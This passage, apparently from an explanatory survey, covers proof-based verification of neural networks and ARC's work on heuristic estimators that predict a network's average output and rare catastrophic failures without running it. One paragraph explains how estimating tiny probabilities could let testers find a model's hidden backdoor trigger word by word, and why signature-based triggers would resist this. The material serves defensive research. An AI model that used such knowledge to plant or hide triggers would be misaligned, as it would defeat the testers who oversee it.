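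The method can still be useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, since a better one should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

Attempts to reach larger language models have had to settle for weaker claims:

- *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to build a proof from the features that an interpretability tool finds in a model, but its authors don't expect those features alone to give a useful guarantee.
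- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses a closing quotation mark. The researchers built the mechanism they verified instead of using the original model's own, and the proof covers only a stated set of prompts. They found a counterexample outside that set.
- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops ways to extend findings about a single input to a small region around it, in models up to about the size of GPT-2.
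- *BlockCert* (2025) studies a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It measures errors on a chosen set of prompts and assumes, without proof, a limit on how much they grow from one part of the model to the next. Its authors do not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

### Presuming independence until there is a reason not to

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way forward may be to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, had already asked how to make such estimates systematically. They start from a habit in number theory, where mathematicians multiply the probabilities of two events if they know of no connection between them, and revise the result if they find one.

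One of their examples asks whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Take b to be no larger than a. Then the sum lies among the a³ whole numbers just above a³. Exactly a of these have the form a³ + b³, and about 0.26a of them are cubes. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given a is

a × 0.26a / a³ = 0.26/a.

Adding this up over all a gives an infinite total, so the estimate is that there are infinitely many solutions, about three of them with a and b below a million. There are none in that range, which would have only about a 5% chance if the estimate were right.

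The estimate ignored a connection between solutions. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

The same kind of reasoning does better on a similar equation. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Presuming independence suggests that there are infinitely many, but that they are very rare. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

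95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

Someone checking values of d in order would have found no exception among the first 422,480. The random-sign argument about M(x) also correctly predicted that the conjecture fails, but it placed the first exception at far too small a value of x.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof before it can give a verdict, this program would always give an estimate and revise it as new arguments came in. They list six properties it should have, but knew of no program with all six when they wrote.

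A correct argument can make even a good estimator's guess worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with nothing else known about them. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the old guess was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to supply can therefore make the guess less accurate without saying anything false. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its guess is probably too high, it should already have lowered the guess.

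The same approach applies to a logic circuit, which is closer to a neural network. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a circuit with three random input bits outputs 1 when exactly one of two internal gates is on. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being on and the output a 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 chance of being 1, or 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and so tend to be on together. An estimator has to account for the connections that matter without tracking every possible one.

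### Estimating a network's output without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, adopted a more measurable goal in 2025. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. The explanation must be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, but it need not make sense to a person.

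Doing only as well as sampling would not help with rare failures, but ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

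Accurate estimates of tiny probabilities could also help testers find hidden triggers. In random text, the ten-word trigger from the previous section has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and fixing the first word correctly raises this to 10⁻³⁶. A tester who could measure that change could find the words one at a time, even if the model's output gave no sign of a near miss. This method could not work in general for triggers that use a digital signature, because it could then be used to forge signatures.

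ARC wants the estimates to come from the network's structure rather than from generalising over examples. Suppose the known structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's estimator should use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for every other input until it is given an explanation of the pattern. This resembles Baker's 2007 view that checked cases are no evidence about unchecked ones. But ARC also believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation, much as Gowers holds that a surprising mathematical statement is true only if there is a reason for it.

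The best result so far is for networks with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. The algorithm tracks averages, variances, correlations and some more complicated relationships between units, and never runs the network on an actual input. For a fixed number of layers, the theory guarantees that the algorithm beats sampling once the layers are wide enough.

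In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples need. There is a 99% chance that N samples would contain no such event. But the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

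Training makes the problem much harder. In a random network, the simplest relationships between units matter most, so the algorithm can ignore nearly all the others. Training can make a few of the complicated relationships important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify them. ARC hopes to gather this information during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. By late 2025 it had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, but had not solved even that case.

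Even very small trained networks are difficult to analyse this way. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider matching random sampling with an estimate of this kind "a major research breakthrough".
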